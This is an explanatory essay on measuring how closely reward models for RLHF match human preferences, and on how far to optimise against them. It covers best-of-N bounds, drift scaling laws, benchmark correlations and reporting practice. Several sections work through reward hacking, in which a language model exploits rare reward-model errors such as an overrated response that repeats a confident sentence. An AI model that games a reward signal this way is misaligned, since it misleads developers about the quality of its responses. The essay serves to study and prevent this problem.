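If all three are true, the candidate with the lowest expected log loss is the right choice. In the earlier example, reward models A and B had log losses of 0.60 and 0.58 nats. The developer would choose B whatever the label entropy was, and so would have no reason to pay for repeated labels.

This reasoning is sound for a lot of routine work. A developer choosing a learning rate will end up using some reward model and can test every version on the same held-out comparisons. But the first premise fails if the developer could do without a reward model, and the second fails if the log losses come from different sets of comparisons. The third is an assumption about how the developer will use the scores, and experiments only partly support it.

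### Decisions that need the distance

Suppose an employee picks the better of two draft replies to each customer, and the company is considering using a reward model instead. The top-ranked model gives one reply in every pair a probability of 73%, and 73% of the held-out labels favor that reply, so its log loss is 0.58 nats. These figures fit two situations. People may split 73 to 27 on every comparison, with the model always finding the more popular reply. Its divergence is then zero, and it does better than a typical employee, who would choose the less popular reply 27% of the time. Or people may be unanimous on every comparison, in which case the model picks the wrong reply 27% of the time and the employee never does.

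A developer can also leave a language model as it is. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine well-known reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then put the copies on a public website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots. After 12,190 votes, four copies were rated clearly above the original and one slightly above it. The other four were rated slightly below it, though within the margin of error. A developer who had tried only those four could still have ranked them and used the winner, even though none was rated above the original.

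Deciding whether to collect more data depends on only part of the distance, the estimation loss due to limited training data, which the developer can estimate without knowing the label entropy. Suppose B's held-out log loss was 0.584 nats after training on 5,000 comparisons and 0.580 after 10,000. If the estimation loss is proportional to 1/n, the second 5,000 comparisons halved it, so more data could remove at most another 0.004 nats. If it is proportional to 1/√n, more data could remove up to about 0.010 nats.

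Deciding whether to change the class of models does require knowing the label entropy. If we use the 1/n figure, the misfit of the whole class is 0.58 − 0.004 minus the label entropy. That is 0.376 nats if the entropy is 0.20, but only 0.006 nats if the entropy is 0.57, in which case a new design is hardly worth the effort.

A developer may also have to tell a regulator or a user how well the reward model's scores reflect people's preferences. A ranking supports the claim that the model was the closest of the twelve the developer tried, but not that its predictions are typically within 10 percentage points of adult users' choices, a claim a regulator could check.

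### How hard to optimise against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the chance of getting an excellent response, but also of getting one that the reward model badly overrates.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off. They assume that every response has a true reward, and write ε² for the average squared difference between score and true reward over responses from the starting language model. Best-of-N makes any given response at most N times as likely, so the average squared error among the selected responses is at most Nε², and the typical error is at most √(Nε²). Their upper bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a good alternative has two terms. One shrinks roughly in proportion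 to 1/N, and the other is √(Nε²), which grows with N.

Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1 and N = 100. Ignoring constants, the second term is 0.1 when ε² = 0.0001 and 1 when ε² = 0.01. A value of 1 covers the whole reward range, so there is no guarantee. A developer who knows only that one reward model has a smaller error than another can't tell which case applies. The best N also depends on the absolute error. This N is roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3), so reducing ε² from 0.01 to 0.0001 allows an N about 4.6 times as large.

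Huang and colleagues also propose a method whose guarantee, unlike that of best-of-N, doesn't weaken as N grows. It weights each response by how far its score exceeds a threshold, which limits the influence of a few very high scores. On a set of school maths problems, best-of-N improved and then got worse as N increased, while the new method held steady. But the best setting for the new method depends on ε, so the developer still needs an estimate of the absolute error.

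A bound on the squared gap doesn't directly give ε, because the squared gap measures errors in probabilities and ε measures errors in scores. If 99% of people prefer one response to another and the model predicts 99.9%, the probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the corresponding score differences are 2.3 apart.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule that seems to avoid measuring the error. Call the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimised language model from the starting one its drift, K. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows in proportion to

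√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Drift beyond about log M brings no further gain and risks making the responses worse. Increasing M from 10,000 to a million multiplies log M by 1.5, and the possible gain by only 1.22.

They tested the dependence on M by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices, then ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A curve in √M explained only 80.3%.

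The rule gives a rate of growth but no stopping point. The full formula replaces M with M times the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a prompt, which nobody knows. In the experiment, the researchers found each peak by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. The rule also gives the same drift for any two reward models trained on the same number of comparisons, even if one is much further from people's choices.

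### One bad response in 10,000

Even a certified small average distance doesn't make strong optimisation safe. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad, such as one that repeats a confident sentence over and over. People prefer an ordinary response to it 99% of the time, but the reward model gives it a 99% chance of winning. The divergence on a comparison between the two is 0.98 × ln 99, or 4.5 nats. Each comparison contains two responses, so about 2 in 10,000 comparisons include a bad one. These add only 0.0009 nats to the average divergence and 0.0002 to the average squared gap. If the model is perfect on everything else, it is well within a certified squared gap of 0.01.

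Best-of-N makes the bad kind much more common:

| N | Drift (nats) | Chance that the N responses include a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% |

Whether a bad response then wins depends on how much the other scores vary. A 99% chance of beating an ordinary response corresponds to a score 4.6 higher. If ordinary scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 10,000 is usually about 3.9 above the average, so best-of-10,000 returns a bad response to about 62% of prompts. With a standard deviation of 2, some ordinary response would almost always outscore the bad one.

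Reinforcement learning can amplify the error faster. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. In an idealised version of this training, which Aouad and colleagues also tested, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. If all ordinary responses have the same score, the share of bad responses rises from 0.01% to 1% at λ = 1, to about half at λ = 2 and to 99% at λ = 3.

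At λ = 2 the drift is 3.9 nats. Best-of-N reaches the same drift with about 130 samples, which include a bad response only 1.3% of the time. Limiting the drift therefore doesn't determine how much damage occurs.

Random testing is unlikely to reveal the problem beforehand. A sample of 10,000 comparisons would include about two with a bad response. With two labels per comparison, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.0153 to the squared gap, about 80 times what the bad responses contribute. Reducing the margin to the size of their contribution would take about 63 million comparisons.

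The example assumes a very large error on a rare kind of response, and real reward models may not make such errors often. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the errors have light tails, meaning very large ones are extremely rare, weakening the penalty on drift can raise the true value of the responses without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, some language models achieve arbitrarily high scores while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, which is some reassurance, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors. Neither the average divergence nor the squared gap shows which case applies.

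### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Researchers can test whether closer reward models are more useful by optimising language models against several of them and comparing the results. Most studies of this kind measure accuracy instead of log loss or distance. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on human votes predicted the public's ratings of the trained models better than the other measures did, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. Liu, Zeng and colleagues later compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer benchmarks.

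Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of about 1,900 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. They also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to questions in maths, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

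Policy training gave a different pattern. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models that averaged around 60, so even the ranking hardly mattered within that range.

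The exceptions were reward models built from a different base model than the language model they trained, or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of these had top benchmark scores but gave much worse results. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model instead of using the model itself.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why accuracy isn't enough for this kind of training. Policy gradient methods, including PPO, make a response more likely if it scores above average, by an amount that depends on how far above average it scores. If the language model's usual responses all get nearly the same score, training changes the model slowly, even if the scores are in perfect order. The researchers call the spread of these scores the reward variance. They prove that the time needed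 to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its choices, varying the mix of responses from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they planned to train, and from a public dataset. They constructed a sixth by moving the true rewards closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

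| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the language model | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the language model | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the language model | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward, which by design has perfect accuracy but low variance, improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from very few reward models, and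 including the squeezed one helps make the correlations with accuracy negative.

More surprisingly, one of the trained reward models initially worked better than the true reward. The true reward has no error, so the closest reward model isn't always the most useful in a short training run. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model varied from one language model to another, so no single ranking can be right for all of them.

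These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies used reward models in different ways. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Policy gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Frick and colleagues used a third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the reward model only selects a better and a worse response for the language model to learn from. Only the order of the scores matters here too, which may be why accuracy predicted their results fairly well.

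The correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ in quality. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to get. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the results of RLHF, but its reward models all had accuracies between about 73% and 76%. A score that also took account of the reasons those models gave for their verdicts had a correlation of 0.95 with the RLHF results.

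The choice of prompts can also reverse the result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gains from policy gradient training, and predicted them much less well than accuracy on the prompts used in that training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Developers should ideally test a reward model on the prompts and language model they will use it with.

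### When a more flexible model has larger errors

Unlike a scalar model, which gives each response a score, a general preference model predicts the choice for each pair directly, so it can represent cycles. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a simple example to show a drawback this flexibility can have.

Suppose a prompt has m responses and n people label every pair. True preferences do follow scores, with each choice probability equal to ½ plus the difference between two scores. The general model uses the share of labels for each pair separately. The scalar model estimates each response's score from its results against all the others, then predicts every pair from the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

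general model: √(ln(m(m − 1)/δ) / (2n))

scalar model: √(2(m − 1) ln(2m/δ) / (nm²))

With 100 labels per pair and 95% confidence, these limits are 21 and 8 percentage points for 20 responses, and 25 and 4 points for 100 responses. Their ratio grows roughly as √m because the scalar model pools the labels from all pairs that include a given response.

These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the general model's actual errors are larger. A separate calculation suggests that they are larger, at least in this example. With 20 responses, the scalar model estimates 19 free parameters and the general model estimates 190, so the scalar model's root mean square error is about a third as large. The largest error matters most under optimisation, because a language model trained against the predictions will tend to find the responses they overrate.

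The example assumes that scores describe people's preferences correctly, which favours the scalar model. In the earlier cycle of 60% majorities, a scalar model's predictions remain 10 percentage points off even with unlimited data, while a general model with 100 labels per pair would typically be off by about 5. Neural networks that predict choices directly also learn from similar comparisons, which presumably reduces their disadvantage. A ranking by held-out log loss would show which model has the smaller average error on the labelled comparisons, but not which has the larger errors for a language model to exploit.

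### What to report beside a ranking

A developer could publish the top-ranked reward model's held-out log loss, how often two people agree, the estimated squared gap, and an upper bound on that gap. The last two come from multiplying the model's errors on repeated labels. The developer could also report these figures for responses from the trained language model, since a bound for a preference dataset may not apply to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the difference in prediction quality between the two settings the reward-model generalization gap.

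A report might contain these hypothetical figures:

| | Preference dataset | Trained language model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with two labels | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Held-out log loss (nats) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Two people agree | 73% | 66% |
| Estimated squared gap | 0.055 | 0.100 |
| Upper bound on the squared gap | 0.072 | 0.138 |

The two bounds hold together with probability at least 0.95 if the comparisons are independent and new to the reward model, and if the two people choose independently. The bounds correspond to root mean square errors of 27 and 37 percentage points.

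The log loss is 0.18 nats higher on the trained model's responses than on the dataset, but people also disagree more about those responses, so some of the increase is label entropy. Based on the rates of agreement, the divergence is between 0.13 and 0.20 nats on the dataset and between 0.23 and 0.28 on the trained model's responses, before accounting for sampling error. With only one label per comparison, the developer couldn't tell whether the reward model had become worse or the choices had become harder to predict.

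Even the ranking of reward models can change with the responses they are tested on. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, of five trained reward models, the one trained only on dataset responses was the most accurate on the dataset and the least accurate on the language model's own responses.

Some of the new comparisons should be between a response from the trained model and one from the starting model, because two responses from the trained model may share the same fault. These comparisons make the error easy to find in the reward model that overrates one response in 10,000. With best-of-10,000 sampling and ordinary scores that have a standard deviation of 1, about 62% of the selected responses would be overrated ones. The reward model would give each of these a 99% chance of beating an ordinary response, while people would almost always prefer the ordinary one. The squared gap would be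 about 0.6 on these comparisons, compared with 0.0002 on random ones.

A developer can also search for errors before training. Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write responses that an ensemble of preference models would agree about, and another to write alternatives that would cause disagreement. A language model, instead of people, then judged 1,600 of the resulting comparisons. The ensemble's average prediction favoured the wrong response in 19.4% of them. Among the comparisons with the most disagreement, the rate was 29.7%. Labelling those first would find errors faster, although it would miss any error that the whole ensemble shares. The developer should report these results separately, because including comparisons chosen for their difficulty would make the average distance look too large.
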